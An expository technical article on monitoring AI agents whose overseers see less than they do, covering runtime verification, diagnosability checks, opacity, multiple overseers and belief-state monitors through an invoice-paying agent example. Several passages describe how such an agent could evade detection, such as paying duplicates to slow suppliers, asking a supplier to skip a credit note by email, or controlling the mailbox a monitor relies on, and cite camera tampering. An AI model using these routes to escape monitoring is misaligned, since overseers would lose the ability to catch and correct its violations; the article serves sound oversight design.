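# Monitoring an AI agent that can perceive more of the world than its overseer

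## What the agent sees, what the overseer sees, and what a monitor can conclude

Monitoring an AI agent means watching what it does as it works and judging whether it follows its rules. An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, today usually with a language model at its core. It opens files, searches the web, runs code and sends messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. The overseer is the person or system responsible for judging the agent's behaviour and intervening. The monitor is the procedure that turns whatever the overseer can observe into a verdict or an estimate of risk. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science that studies such procedures, shares much of its theory with fault diagnosis in engineering and with the logic of knowledge.

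An agent often perceives more than its overseer does, which makes it harder to monitor. Suppose a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. For each invoice, the agent can check the company's records to see whether the company has already paid the same bill. One invoice in ten is a duplicate. The agent either pays the invoice or holds it for a person to look at. The overseer gets a log with one word per invoice, "paid" or "held". The agent must never pay a duplicate, but the overseer can't tell from the log which invoices are duplicates.

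Real agents can perceive more than their overseers for several reasons. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it drew on, that coding assistants do part of their work in the background, and that evaluating everything a model read and did takes longer as tasks get harder. Agents also act quickly and across many systems at once, as a Social Science Research Council primer on human oversight notes. Some of what shapes an agent's next step stays inside the model, though a good deal is currently readable because models write down their reasoning and store their memories in words. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, think models are likely to become less readable; future systems might, for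 instance, store their memories as vectors of numbers that nobody can read directly.

### Runs and traces

A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, including everything the overseer cannot see. The trace is the part of a run that the overseer observes. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* treats a system as the set of all its possible runs. For a game of poker, that could be every possible deal with every possible sequence of bids.

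An observation function connects the two. The version that Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives is about as simple as one could ask for. List the basic facts that can be true or false at any step. For the invoice agent these are *duplicate*, *paid* and *held*. An event is the set of facts that are true at one step, and a run is a sequence of events. Now mark the facts the overseer can see, and call that set V. The observation function keeps the visible part of each event and deletes the rest:

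obs(event) = event ∩ V

With V = {paid, held}, the run {duplicate, paid}, {held}, {paid} becomes the trace {paid}, {held}, {paid}. (Bollig's own usage differs: there "trace" means the full execution.)

Two runs are indistinguishable if they produce the same trace. Each word in the invoice log fits two events, one with a duplicate and one without, so a log of three invoices always fits 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. If the log reads "paid, paid, paid", only one of those runs follows the rule, compared with two for "paid, held, paid" and all eight for "held, held, held".

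Small changes to the observation function can affect what the overseer can infer. In Bollig's basic set-up, every step leaves a mark in the trace, even if the mark is blank, so the overseer can count steps. Suppose that whenever an invoice looks suspicious, the agent takes an extra step to open an old payment record, and the log doesn't show what that step was. The overseer can infer the suspicion if the log leaves a blank line for the step, but not if it skips blank steps, because runs that differ only in that step then look the same.

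The same state can produce different observations. Lang and colleagues allow for this noise by giving each observation a probability given the state. They assume that observations depend only on the state, not directly on the agent's actions. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption, so the agent's choice of action can directly affect what the human sees. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worry about the extreme case, a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening.

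### What the overseer knows

The standard definition of knowledge in this field comes from work on networks of computers. A processor knows a fact, according to *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, exactly when the fact holds at every point that the processor cannot distinguish from the actual one. Put in terms of monitoring: the overseer knows that something happened if it happened in every run that fits the trace. One exception is enough to destroy the knowledge. After "paid, paid, paid", seven of the eight possible runs contain a violation, and the overseer still does not know that there was one. (Counting runs is not the same as weighing them, either. The one innocent run may well be the likeliest.)

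Bollig derives the monitor's verdicts from this definition. The verdict is "violated" if the rule fails in every run that fits the trace, "satisfied" if it holds in every such run, and "unknown" otherwise. For the invoices processed so far, the monitor can return "satisfied" only if the agent held all of them. A single payment makes the verdict "unknown". The monitor can never return "violated", because every trace fits some run in which all the paid invoices were genuine. In fault diagnosis, such a system is called not diagnosable. A rule containing the word "never" adds a second uncertainty, which even an overseer who saw everything would face, because the agent might pay a duplicate tomorrow.

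The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator typed in the treatment values and then corrected them so quickly that the machine never registered the correction. The screen showed the new values while the machine delivered the old ones. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) compares this run with another in which the operator presses the same keys and the machine does process the edit. The operator sees the same thing in both runs, so by the definition above, the operator does not know that the machine is ready, however alert or well trained. Moses and Shamo propose changing the display to show whether the machine has processed the edit.

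The definition quantifies over possible runs, so the verdict depends on which runs someone has listed as possible. Moses and Shamo use the example of a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light always works and it is off, the driver knows the fluid is above the critical level. If the light might be broken, the driver no longer knows this, even though the dashboard looks the same. Similarly, an overseer who is entitled to assume that the agent always holds duplicates can rule out every run in which it pays one. Even the log "paid, paid, paid" then gets the verdict "satisfied", but that verdict is based entirely on the assumption and not on the log.

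### Not recorded, not read, not understood

An overseer can miss a duplicate payment for largely unrelated reasons. Treating these reasons as one problem is a mistake because their remedies differ.

The record may not contain the fact a monitor needs. In the invoice log described earlier, a monitor can't identify the duplicates from a column of "paid" and "held". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions work that had this problem when replaying agents' histories through automatic rule-checkers, because the records lacked approvals and timestamps. A rule such as "pay only after a manager approves" can't be checked if approvals aren't recorded. The same paper notes that commercial model providers hide the cached internal state on their servers, so a monitor can't directly check whether an agent's cache was actually restored to an earlier point when it was supposed to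 be.

The fact may also be in the record without anyone having read it. If the log has columns for supplier and invoice number, many duplicates can be found. But if it runs to four thousand lines a day and the overseer samples fifty, most of them will be missed. Some designs deliberately limit what gets read. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a gate with fixed rules selects certain pending actions, and only those go to a language model that can block them, because each model review takes money and time. The other actions stay in the log without that review.

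Finally, the overseer may read a fact and fail to understand it. For example, a supplier sends a bill, changes its name, and then sends the same bill again under a different number. The overseer reads both entries and mistakes them for two ordinary payments.

The formal results about monitoring can only concern facts missing from the record, because under their definition of knowledge, the observer knows every conclusion that follows from the trace. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and no human has it. Moses and Shamo, citing an earlier author, remark that an omniscient chess player would know the result of the game after the opening move. They therefore model a more human reader, who takes in what the display shows, draws a few automatic conclusions (such as that one number is larger than another), and then applies a fixed set of learned rules once. They call such a reader sound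 if the starting facts and the rules are true in every run the system can produce.

They then prove that a sound human reader never knows anything that the ideal reader does not. The human's conclusion depends only on what the human sees, so the human draws the same conclusion in every run that looks the same. Because the human is sound, that conclusion is true in each of those runs, and the ideal reader knows whatever is true in all of them.

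Negative formal results therefore apply to real monitors much better than positive ones do. If an ideal reader of the invoice log cannot know that a violation occurred, neither can an auditor or a language model reading the same log, however capable. Somebody may still guess right, but any rule that infers "duplicate" from "paid" will be wrong in some run with an identical log. If an ideal reader could detect every violation, the log contains the necessary facts, but a real monitor may still not read them or understand what they mean.

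### Ways for a monitor to be wrong

A missed violation is a run that breaks the rule without the monitor reporting it. A false alarm is a report of a violation in a run that contains none. Delay is the number of steps between a violation and the report. An answer of "unknown" counts as a miss if the rule was broken, so a monitor can be useless even if it never makes a false report. For example, the invoice monitor that reports a violation only when its evidence proves one never raises a false alarm, but it misses every duplicate the agent pays.

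When a guilty run and an innocent run produce the same trace, the monitor must treat them the same way. If it raises the alarm with probability p on that trace, it falsely flags the innocent run with probability p and misses the guilty one with probability 1 − p. Tuning the monitor only changes p, so fewer misses on that trace mean more false alarms. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) derives a result of this form for language-model agents whose actions are each permitted but whose reason for acting is not. In that setting, a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot flag anything. The paper allows three responses: accept false alarms, audit samples from different contexts after the fact, or compare runs with each other.

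Delay has two sources. The evidence may come late, as when an honest supplier returns the second payment and the word "refund" appears in the log a month later. The monitor also takes time to run, which *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* lists as a drawback of monitors built on language models. How much delay is tolerable depends on what the overseer can still undo. The overseer can stop a bank transfer if the verdict comes before it, but a day later can at best try to get the money back.

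### When one view is more informative than another

Statistics gives "the agent sees more" an exact meaning. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. View A is more informative than view B if, in every decision problem, any expected losses achievable with B are also achievable with A. ("More" here includes "equally".) Checking every decision problem is impractical, but there is another test. A is more informative if someone who has only A could produce B from it, using coin flips if necessary, without knowing the true state. Emmons and colleagues use this second test as their definition and require a single recipe that works for all states, since a recipe that varied with the state would rely on knowing the state.

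The agent's view of an invoice passes the test, because deleting the duplicate flag from it leaves the overseer's log. The flag can't be worked out from the word "paid". Emmons and colleagues would say the agent has private information, meaning that no function computes what the agent observed from what the overseer observed.

When both views are noisy, adding random errors to the better one can sometimes reproduce the worse one. Suppose one log marks duplicates with a flag that is wrong 5% of the time, and another log has a flag that is wrong 20% of the time. Flipping a random one in six of the better flags gives them exactly the error rate of the worse ones (5/6 × 5% + 1/6 × 95% = 20%). Economists call this garbling. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem as follows: one view is a garbling of another exactly when every ideal decision-maker, in every problem, does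 at least as well with the ungarbled one. Blackwell had proved this equivalence in 1951 for cases with only two hypotheses, such as the monitor's choice between "violated" and "not violated". *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that errors of the first and second kinds are enough to describe the comparison in such cases. For a monitor, these are false alarms and missed violations, so the more informative log is the one that allows a miss rate at least as low at any tolerated rate of false alarms.

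*Weighted Garbling* (2024) stresses that many pairs of views cannot be ranked, because each is more useful for some purposes. This is true of a log that lists supplier names without amounts and one that lists amounts without names. It can also be true of what an agent and its overseer see, if the agent sees the company's records and the overseer sees the bank's.

When one view can be ranked above another, a single ideal decision-maker never loses by having the better one. The usual reference is a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Intuitively, the decision-maker can always ignore the extra information and decide as before, just as an overseer who gets the duplicate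 flag can disregard it.

Extra information is guaranteed not to hurt a decision-maker only if looking takes no time or effort and doesn't change the thing observed, and if the decision-maker reasons perfectly and acts alone. Emmons and colleagues note that in games with competing interests, making a fact common knowledge can leave every player worse off. Human overseers also fail to meet the conditions, because each extra line of log takes time to read. Adding columns to the invoice log records more facts, but it can also leave more of them unread.

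## Checking whether a violation can be detected at all

Before building a monitor for the invoice agent, a designer can check whether any monitor that reads the same log could detect a violation. The check needs an observation function and a model of the system that describes every run that could occur, but it doesn't need recordings of real runs. The idea comes from the study of discrete-event systems, which move between distinct states as events happen. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) gave the check the form that later work builds on. The paper deals with hidden faults in machines, but a rule violation that the overseer can't see directly can take the place of the fault.

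### Knowing within D steps

Write e for the violation, in this case paying a duplicate. Bollig puts the requirement in one line:

G(e → X^D K P e)

The symbols read as follows:

- G: at every step of every run,
- e →: if a violation happens at that step, then
- X^D: D steps later,
- K: the overseer knows that
- P e: a violation has happened, just now or at some earlier step.

The formula means that whenever the agent breaks the rule, the overseer knows D steps later that it has done so. As before, K means true in every run that fits the trace. A system is diagnosable if the formula holds for some fixed number D. Without the P, the formula would require the overseer to know that a violation was happening at that later step, which is usually false.

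The definition assumes an overseer who remembers the whole trace. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one odd log entry reveals a fault and the later entries look normal. Someone who looked only at the latest entry would then no longer know about the fault. An overseer who remembers the full trace and knows at step 10 that a violation has happened still knows it at step 50, but a company that deletes its logs every week doesn't have this guarantee.

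### One matching pair is enough to fail

Bollig proves that the formula fails for a given D exactly when, for some step k, the model contains two runs with the same trace from the start through step k + D, one with a violation at step k and the other with no violation through step k + D.

To prove this, first suppose the formula fails. Then some run has a violation at step k that the overseer doesn't know about at step k + D. This means another run with the same trace up to that point has no violations, and that run is the clean partner. Conversely, suppose such a pair exists. At step k + D of the violating run, the clean run still fits everything the overseer has seen, so the overseer doesn't know about the violation and the formula fails.

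The test doesn't account for how likely the pair is. The system fails if one duplicate payment in a million leaves the same trace as a clean run, just as it would if all of them did. This makes the test strict, but a pass means that every violation leaves a trace that no clean run would leave.

A detector is a monitor that can only sound an alarm or stay silent, depending on the trace so far. Ideally, it stays silent on every clean run and sounds the alarm from D steps after any violation onwards. Bollig shows that such a detector exists exactly when the system is diagnosable with delay D.

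If the system is diagnosable, a detector can sound the alarm whenever every run that fits the trace contains a violation. It can't raise a false alarm, because a clean run always fits its own trace. The formula guarantees that the alarm sounds within D steps of a violation, and it stays on because the overseer never loses the knowledge that a violation occurred. If the system is not diagnosable, a matching pair of runs exists. Any detector receives the same trace from both runs at step k + D, so it can't sound the alarm for one and stay silent for the other, as it would need to.

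A single overseer who can detect every violation can also rule violations out. Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable with delay D exactly when, in any run that has stayed clean, the overseer always knows that there was no violation up to D steps ago. Otherwise some clean run would form a matching pair with a run that broke the rule D or more steps earlier, since both would have the same trace. So if an overseer is certain to learn of every duplicate payment within 30 days, and the ledger is clean, they can also confirm that it had no duplicate payments up to 30 days ago.

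### Four small systems

Bollig's notes illustrate the definition with four systems. In each, the overseer sees the signals p and r but not the error e, and a clean run shows p at every step forever. The systems differ in what a run with an error looks like.

| System | A run with an error | Can the overseer detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | p for a while, p with a hidden error, one more p, then r forever | Yes, with delay 2 |
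| S2 | p for a while, p with a hidden error, then p forever | No |
| S3 | p for a while, one blank step in which the error happens, then p forever | Yes, at once (delay 0) |
| S4 | p for a while, p with a hidden error, any finite number of p's, then r forever | Yes, eventually, but with no fixed delay |

S2 is the invoice log in miniature, since the error changes nothing that the overseer can see.

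In S3 the overseer detects the error immediately, from a missing p. Bollig and colleagues give the delay for this system as 0, as do the notes, except for one passage that mistakenly rules out immediate detection. If the log skipped blank steps, a run with an error would look like any other, and the system would no longer be diagnosable.

In S4, every run with an error eventually shows r, and r never appears without an error, so every error is eventually detected. But for any D, some run keeps showing p for longer than D steps. S4 therefore fails the original formula for every D, though it satisfies a weaker one that replaces "D steps later" with "eventually".

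This can happen only because, in the model of S4, p may continue for any length of time after an error but not forever. Bollig notes that without such rules about the infinite future, a system with finitely many states that guarantees eventual detection also guarantees it within a fixed delay. Designers can easily write such a rule into a model without noticing, for example by assuming that the supplier is bound to complain sooner or later. An overseer who relies on that assumption will eventually hear of every duplicate payment, but can never confirm that an old payment was not a duplicate, because a complaint may still come.

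### Searching for the pair

If a model has finitely many states, a computer can search for a matching pair directly. The method here adapts the one in Cassez's *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) to Bollig's setting, where every step leaves a mark in the trace, even if that mark is a blank.

1. Remove any state from which no permitted run can continue.
2. Take one copy of the model and attach a counter. The counter is off until a violation happens, reads 0 at that step, and then goes up by one at each step until it reaches D.
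3. Take a second copy and delete every step that contains a violation. This copy can only produce clean runs.
4. Start both copies at the beginning and move them in lockstep. Allow a joint move only if the overseer would see the same thing in both copies.
5. List every combination of states and counter that the two copies can reach. If the counter reads D in any of them, the system isn't diagnosable with delay D. If it never does, the system is.

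A model with n states has at most n × n × (D + 2) combinations, because the counter has D + 2 settings, including "off". A model with 1,000 states and a delay of D = 30 has at most 32 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can search. The computation needed grows polynomially with the size of the model and with D.

To find out whether any D would do, replace the counter with a flag that records whether the first copy has broken the rule. Then look for a loop in which the first copy has broken it and the second hasn't. The two copies can go round the loop as often as they like, so their traces stay the same for any length of time. Conversely, there are only finitely many combinations, so a pair that matches for long enough must come back to one it has already visited. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, presents this construction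 under the name "twin plant". (It assumes a model without rules like the one in S4.)

Cassez derives a limit from the same reasoning: if a system with n states is diagnosable, it is diagnosable within 2n² steps. A binary search up to that limit finds the smallest delay that works. With 1,000 states the limit is two million, so about 21 checks are enough. Checking whether a system is diagnosable at all takes time proportional to the square of the model's size. Finding the smallest delay by binary search takes time proportional to the fourth power, though Cassez cites another method that needs only the third.

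Ordinary model-checking software such as SPIN can run the search, and when the answer is no, it returns a counterexample: two runs that look identical in the log. This is probably the most useful output for someone designing a log, because any difference between the two runs is a candidate for a new column. The search also takes much less computation than building the full detector, which can require exponentially many states.

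Dead ends and silent loops can make a diagnosability check give the wrong answer. A dead end is a state where the run stops, and a silent loop is a cycle of steps that leave no mark in the trace. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) gives a small system that contains both. The system is diagnosable, but a search published in 2011, whose authors believed it needed no assumptions about such features, reports that it isn't. One common repair is to add an invisible loop to each dead end so that every run can continue. Zhang's example shows that this can turn a diagnosable system into one that isn't, although Cassez recommends the repair and states that it leaves the answer unchanged.

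Dead ends are a problem because the usual definition of diagnosability requires detection only in runs that continue long enough after the violation. Suppose the agent pays a duplicate, closes its session and does nothing more. That run never becomes long enough, so the system can count as diagnosable even though the overseer never finds out. Logging a line every day, whether or not the agent does anything, fixes this because no run ever ends.

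If deadlines are in days or seconds rather than steps, the model needs clocks. Cassez describes the same two-copy search for this case, with a clock that starts at the violation. Timestamps alone can be enough to detect a violation. In one of Cassez's examples, an event b follows an event a within three time units in clean runs and later than that in faulty ones, so the gap shows whether a fault occurred. When Cassez changes a threshold in the model from 3 to 2, clean and faulty runs can both have a gap of 2.7 units, and the system is no longer diagnosable. Clocks also make the problem considerably harder in the worst case. If whole days are precise enough, it's simpler to let one step stand for one day.

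### The invoices

Suppose the agent handles one invoice a day, so each step is a day. With the original log, the search succeeds almost at once. On day 1, the first copy pays a duplicate and the second pays a genuine invoice, and both log lines read "paid". From day 2 on, both copies hold every invoice. The traces stay identical forever, so the system is not diagnosable for any D.

Now suppose that whenever the company pays a duplicate, the supplier sends a credit note, a document stating that it owes the money back. Suppose also that the note always reaches the overseer's log directly within 30 days, and that suppliers send credit notes for no other reason. The search then finds no pair. If the first copy pays a duplicate on day k, a credit note appears in its trace by day k + 30. The second copy has paid no duplicates, so its trace contains no credit note, and the two traces no longer match.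 The system is diagnosable with a delay of 30 days, and the detector only needs to sound the alarm at the first credit note.

Each assumption is needed. If a few suppliers keep the money from a duplicate payment and send no credit note, that run looks like a clean run. If suppliers also send credit notes for returned goods, a clean run can contain one, so the overseer needs to see the reason on the note. If the notes always come but have no deadline, the invoices behave like S4.

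The formula only requires the overseer to know that some violation has happened. After the first credit note, the overseer always knows this, so the formula is true of every later duplicate, even one that nobody notices. To recover the money, the overseer needs to know which payments were duplicates. The designer should therefore define a separate e for each payment and test whether the overseer would learn of that one. Cassez points out that a problem with several types of fault splits into one test per type. For the invoices, a credit note has to name the payment it refers to. Otherwise, when two payments are outstanding and one note arrives, the overseer can't tell which payment was the duplicate.

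### Why it helps against an agent that sees more

The agent knows which invoices are duplicates and may also know, for example, which suppliers are slow with their paperwork. It might try to avoid detection by paying duplicates only to the slowest suppliers. In the model with credit notes, this delays the credit note, but it still arrives by day 30.

No policy that stays inside the model can do better, because the search covers every run in the model and a policy can only select among those runs. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict the agent's policy or understand how it reasons. This is useful when the agent is a language model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) describes formally verifying language models before deployment as impractical because their internal reasoning is opaque. The two-copy search instead needs a list of what the agent can do with its tools and what each action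 leaves in the trace, and it can treat the agent's choices as completely free.

The test's result depends on that list being complete. Suppose the agent can also send email, but the designer left this out. After paying a duplicate, the agent emails the supplier and asks it to set the money against the next order. The supplier agrees and sends no credit note. The test didn't cover this run because it isn't in the model, so the result is wrong for the company even though it is correct for the model.

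When in doubt, it is safer to include an action in the model than to leave it out. Adding runs can create new matching pairs but can't remove any, so if a model with too many runs passes the test, the real system passes too. However, the extra runs may make the model fail because of a pair that could never occur.

Taken to the extreme, this gives a model in which anything can happen at any step, which Bollig describes as the setting of classical runtime monitoring. No hidden violation is ever detectable in that model, because for every run with a violation it also contains an otherwise identical run without it. A system can be diagnosable only because its model excludes some runs, so it helps to ask what enforces each exclusion. In the example, the supplier's bookkeeping produces the credit notes, and the agent can interfere with that only by persuading the supplier. If the notes arrived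 in a mailbox that the agent manages, the agent would be enforcing the exclusion, and the designer would have assumed what needed to be checked.

If the test fails, one remedy is to add sensors. Another is to restrict what the agent may do, and in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) design the controller and the diagnosis together for this sort of reason.

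### Opacity

In computer security the goal is often the reverse. A system is opaque with respect to a secret event s if an observer can never become certain that s has happened. In Bollig's notation:

G ¬K P s

This means the observer never knows, at any step of any run, that s has happened. In Bollig's example, outsiders may see logins and access to public files but should never be sure that someone opened a confidential file.

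Opacity is the worst case for an overseer because every violation goes undetected forever. A system that isn't diagnosable only has to let some violation go undetected beyond any given delay. Many systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque. If half the suppliers send credit notes and the other half keep the money, the overseer becomes certain of some duplicate payments and never of others. If the log shows only "paid" and "held", the invoices are opaque, but the overseer can still become certain that the agent has paid no duplicates if every line reads "held". A stricter, two-sided form of opacity rules this out by requiring that the overseer never know whether a violation has happened.

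Opacity is much harder to check than diagnosability. Two matching runs are enough to show that a system isn't diagnosable. Showing that it isn't opaque requires finding a trace for which *every* matching run contains the secret, so the checker has to track the whole set of states the system might be in. A model with 40 states has 1,600 pairs of states but about 1.1 trillion sets of them. A computer can examine the sets one at a time without storing them all, so it needs only a moderate amount of memory, but the time can grow exponentially.

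Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for these problems.

Bollig proves the hardness by turning a known PSPACE-complete problem into a question about opacity. The problem is to decide whether a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it, accepts every possible string. Bollig constructs a system in which a secret run begins with the hidden event s and continues with any string, while a public run begins with a blank step and continues with a string that the automaton accepts. The observer sees a blank and then a string in both cases. If the automaton accepts every string, each secret run looks the same as some public run, so the observer can never tell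 that s has happened. If the automaton rejects even one string, that string can only come from a secret run, and an observer who sees it in full knows that s has happened. A fast test for opacity would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the automaton accepts every string.

### Several overseers

A company's accounts department might see credit notes while its treasury sees refunds at the bank. Suppose each watches for duplicate payments without sharing what it sees. A system is codiagnosable if, within D steps of every violation, at least one overseer knows that it has happened. It needn't be the same overseer each time. Bollig and colleagues show that, as with a single overseer, separate detectors can detect every violation within D steps without false alarms if and only if the system meets this condition.

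One of Bollig's examples shows why dividing the work between two overseers can work. At the step after the hidden error, a signal appears that either only the first overseer or only the second can see, so one of them always catches the error, though neither could catch every error alone.

In other systems, only someone who sees both logs can detect a violation. In another of Bollig's examples, a clean run starts with a signal to one of two overseers, and a run with an error starts with no signal to either. An overseer who gets no signal can't tell whether there was an error or the signal went to the other overseer, so neither can ever raise the alarm. Someone with both logs would see that both are blank and know there was an error.

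With several overseers, detecting every violation also no longer guarantees that any overseer can rule violations out. In the example where one of the two overseers always catches the error, neither can certify that a run was clean, because the other may have noticed an error that it missed. If the accounts department detects no violations in a month, there may still have been some among the payments whose refunds go to the treasury. To certify the month as clean, each department would also have to know that the other had raised no alarm.

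The test also takes more computation with several overseers. A violation goes unnoticed if there is a clean run that looks the same to the first overseer, another that looks the same to the second, and so on. The search therefore has to track one violating copy of the system and one clean copy per overseer at the same time. With 100 states and two overseers, that is a million combinations before adding the counter. With five overseers, it is a trillion. Cassez (2010) proves in *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, like opacity. Bollig's notes and the 2011 paper that Zhang corrects both describe it as solvable in polynomial time, which is true only if the number of overseers is fixed in advance. If the company can merge the overseers' logs, the search needs only two copies again.

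## Building a monitor that claims only what it knows

A system can fail the diagnosability check and still produce some traces that settle whether the agent broke a rule. A monitor can recognise these traces by keeping a list of every hidden state the system could be in, given what the overseer has seen so far. At first the list contains the possible starting states. Whenever a log line arrives, the monitor does the following:

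1. For each state on the list, find every state that could come next.
2. Keep only the ones that fit the new log line.
3. Remove any state from which no permitted run can continue.
4. Apply the earlier definitions of "violated", "satisfied" and "unknown" to the runs that pass through the remaining states.

Each state must include any fact about the past the rule depends on, such as whether the agent has already paid a duplicate. The monitor can then discard old log lines, because the list keeps everything in them that could affect a later verdict.

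### A trace worked by hand

Suppose the agent handles a batch of three invoices, one a day, and at most one of them is a duplicate. If the agent pays the duplicate, the supplier sends a credit note on one of the next two days. Suppliers send credit notes for no other reason. The log shows payments, holds and credit notes, and the rule is that the agent pays no duplicate in this batch. Four hidden states are enough:

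- **clean:** the agent has paid no duplicate,
- **paid today:** the agent paid a duplicate today,
- **paid yesterday:** the agent paid a duplicate yesterday and no credit note has come,
- **note received:** the agent paid a duplicate and the credit note has come.

| Day | Log | States on the list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paid | clean, paid today | unknown |
| 2 | held | clean, paid yesterday | unknown |
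| 3 | paid | clean, paid today | unknown |
| 4 | credit note | note received | violated |

On day 3 the monitor drops "paid yesterday", because in that case a credit note would have arrived by now. This clears the payment from day 1, but the agent has just made another. The credit note on day 4 rules out "clean".

If no credit note comes on day 4 or 5, only "clean" is left on day 5. The batch is over, so the agent can no longer break the rule and the verdict is "satisfied".

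Suppose a credit note arrives on day 6 after all. No state on the list can produce it, so the list becomes empty and the model must be wrong somewhere. Perhaps this supplier is slow, or also sends credit notes for returned goods. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) gives this case its own verdict, "assumptions contradicted", and its algorithm tests for it first. A program that skipped the test could report either "violated" or "satisfied", because any statement is trivially true of every run when there are no runs.

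### The cost of the list

A model with n states has 2ⁿ possible lists. Suppose the supplier has 30 days to send the credit note and the batch is much longer. The model now needs 32 states: "clean", "note received", and one for each possible number of days since the duplicate payment. The duplicate could be any payment from the last 30 days, so each of the 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) patterns of "paid" and "held" over those days gives a different list.

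Working out all the lists in advance is called the subset construction. Here a designer could merge most of the lists, because the verdict depends only on how recent the last payment was, but some models don't allow this. A monitor can usually avoid the problem by computing lists only as it needs them. It then stores one list of at most 32 states and updates it once per log line.

Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) point out in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that the standard way of turning a temporal logic rule into a complete monitor can produce a number of states doubly exponential in the rule's length, though they add that rules are usually short.

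Exact times make the list harder to store, since a clock can take infinitely many values. Cimatti and colleagues therefore group clock values into "zones", sets described by inequalities such as "between 3 and 5 days since the payment". The number of zones can grow exponentially with the number of observations, so they measured how long updates took in practice. In a sequence of 100 events, 40 of them hidden, an update took 25 microseconds on average and 116 at most. The time rose steadily during each stretch of hidden events and fell at the next visible one. Updates slowed down much more in a model of jobs competing for two resources, where the slowest took 0.1 milliseconds with two jobs and 1.3 seconds with nine.

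### Losing information

Suppose two monitors use the same model, but one reads the log with some columns removed. More runs fit the reduced log, including all those that fit the full one. If the rule fails in every run that fits the reduced log, it also fails in every run that fits the full one, and likewise if it holds. Removing a column can therefore change a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" to "unknown", but it can't reverse the verdict unless no run fits the full log.

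Cimatti and colleagues prove a general version of this. They order the verdicts by how specific they are, with "unknown" lowest, "satisfied" and "violated" side by side above it, and "assumptions contradicted" at the top. They show that more precise observations, stronger assumptions or a later time never move the verdict down this order. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" can therefore only stay the same or change to "assumptions contradicted".

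If the assumptions are true, the actual run is always among those that fit the trace, so any definite verdict is correct. A verdict of "violated" from a sparse log is then as reliable as one from a full log. However, a sparse log produces definite verdicts less often and reveals fewer false assumptions. For example, an overseer who stopped receiving credit notes after day 5 would keep the verdict "satisfied" and never see the note that contradicts it.

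The result applies only if the monitor treats missing information as missing. Suppose the credit-note feed fails on day 4. A note may or may not have arrived, so the correct list is "clean, paid yesterday, note received". If the feed works on day 5 and shows nothing, "clean" and "note received" remain, and the verdict is "unknown". A monitor that read the outage as "no credit note" would report "satisfied" on day 5, even if a note had arrived during the outage. This mistake seems easy to make, because logs often use an empty field for both "nothing happened" and "nobody recorded anything".

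### Filling gaps with assumptions about the system

Assumptions can let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Cimatti and colleagues simulated a sequence of ten events, each following the last after 50 to 100 time units, with a rule that the tenth had to come within 675 units of the first. A monitor that doesn't assume this spacing can report a violation only once 675 units have passed. A monitor that does can calculate after the seventh event, for example, that the remaining three steps will take 150 to 300 units. The rule is therefore certain to hold if at most 375 units have passed, and certain to fail if more than 525 have. In 1,000 random runs, the monitor reached a verdict before the tenth event 522 times with the assumption and 33 times without it.

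Assumptions also let a monitor reach verdicts about events that never appear in the log. In another simulation, a machine on a conveyor belt normally takes 8 to 10 time units per item, but 7 to 9 after a permanent hidden fault. The monitor sees when each item starts and stops, but only to within a two-unit window.

One of the paper's examples shows how the monitor can still detect the fault. The first item starts at time 1 and stops between 8 and 10, which fits both a healthy and a faulty machine. The second starts between 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18. Taken alone, this also fits a healthy machine, because the item could have taken 8 units. But a healthy machine would have finished the first item no earlier than 9 and started the second no earlier than 11, so it couldn't have finished the second before 19, and the machine must be faulty. The monitor detected the fault after two observations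 in 93 of 1,000 simulated faulty runs, and the slowest detection took 77 observations.

These simulations generated every run from the assumptions, so they don't show what happens when an assumption is false. The monitor can detect a false assumption only if the log conflicts with it. A late credit note conflicts with the assumption about deadlines, so the monitor reports "assumptions contradicted", which proves that an assumption is false. But if a supplier keeps the money from a duplicate payment, the monitor reports "satisfied" on day 5 and nothing in the log will correct it. The absence of "assumptions contradicted" therefore doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

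As a precaution, the overseer can run a second copy of the monitor with a doubtful assumption removed. If both copies return "violated", the verdict doesn't depend on that assumption. If the second returns "unknown" instead, the overseer knows which assumption to investigate before acting.

### Filling gaps with constraints on unseen values

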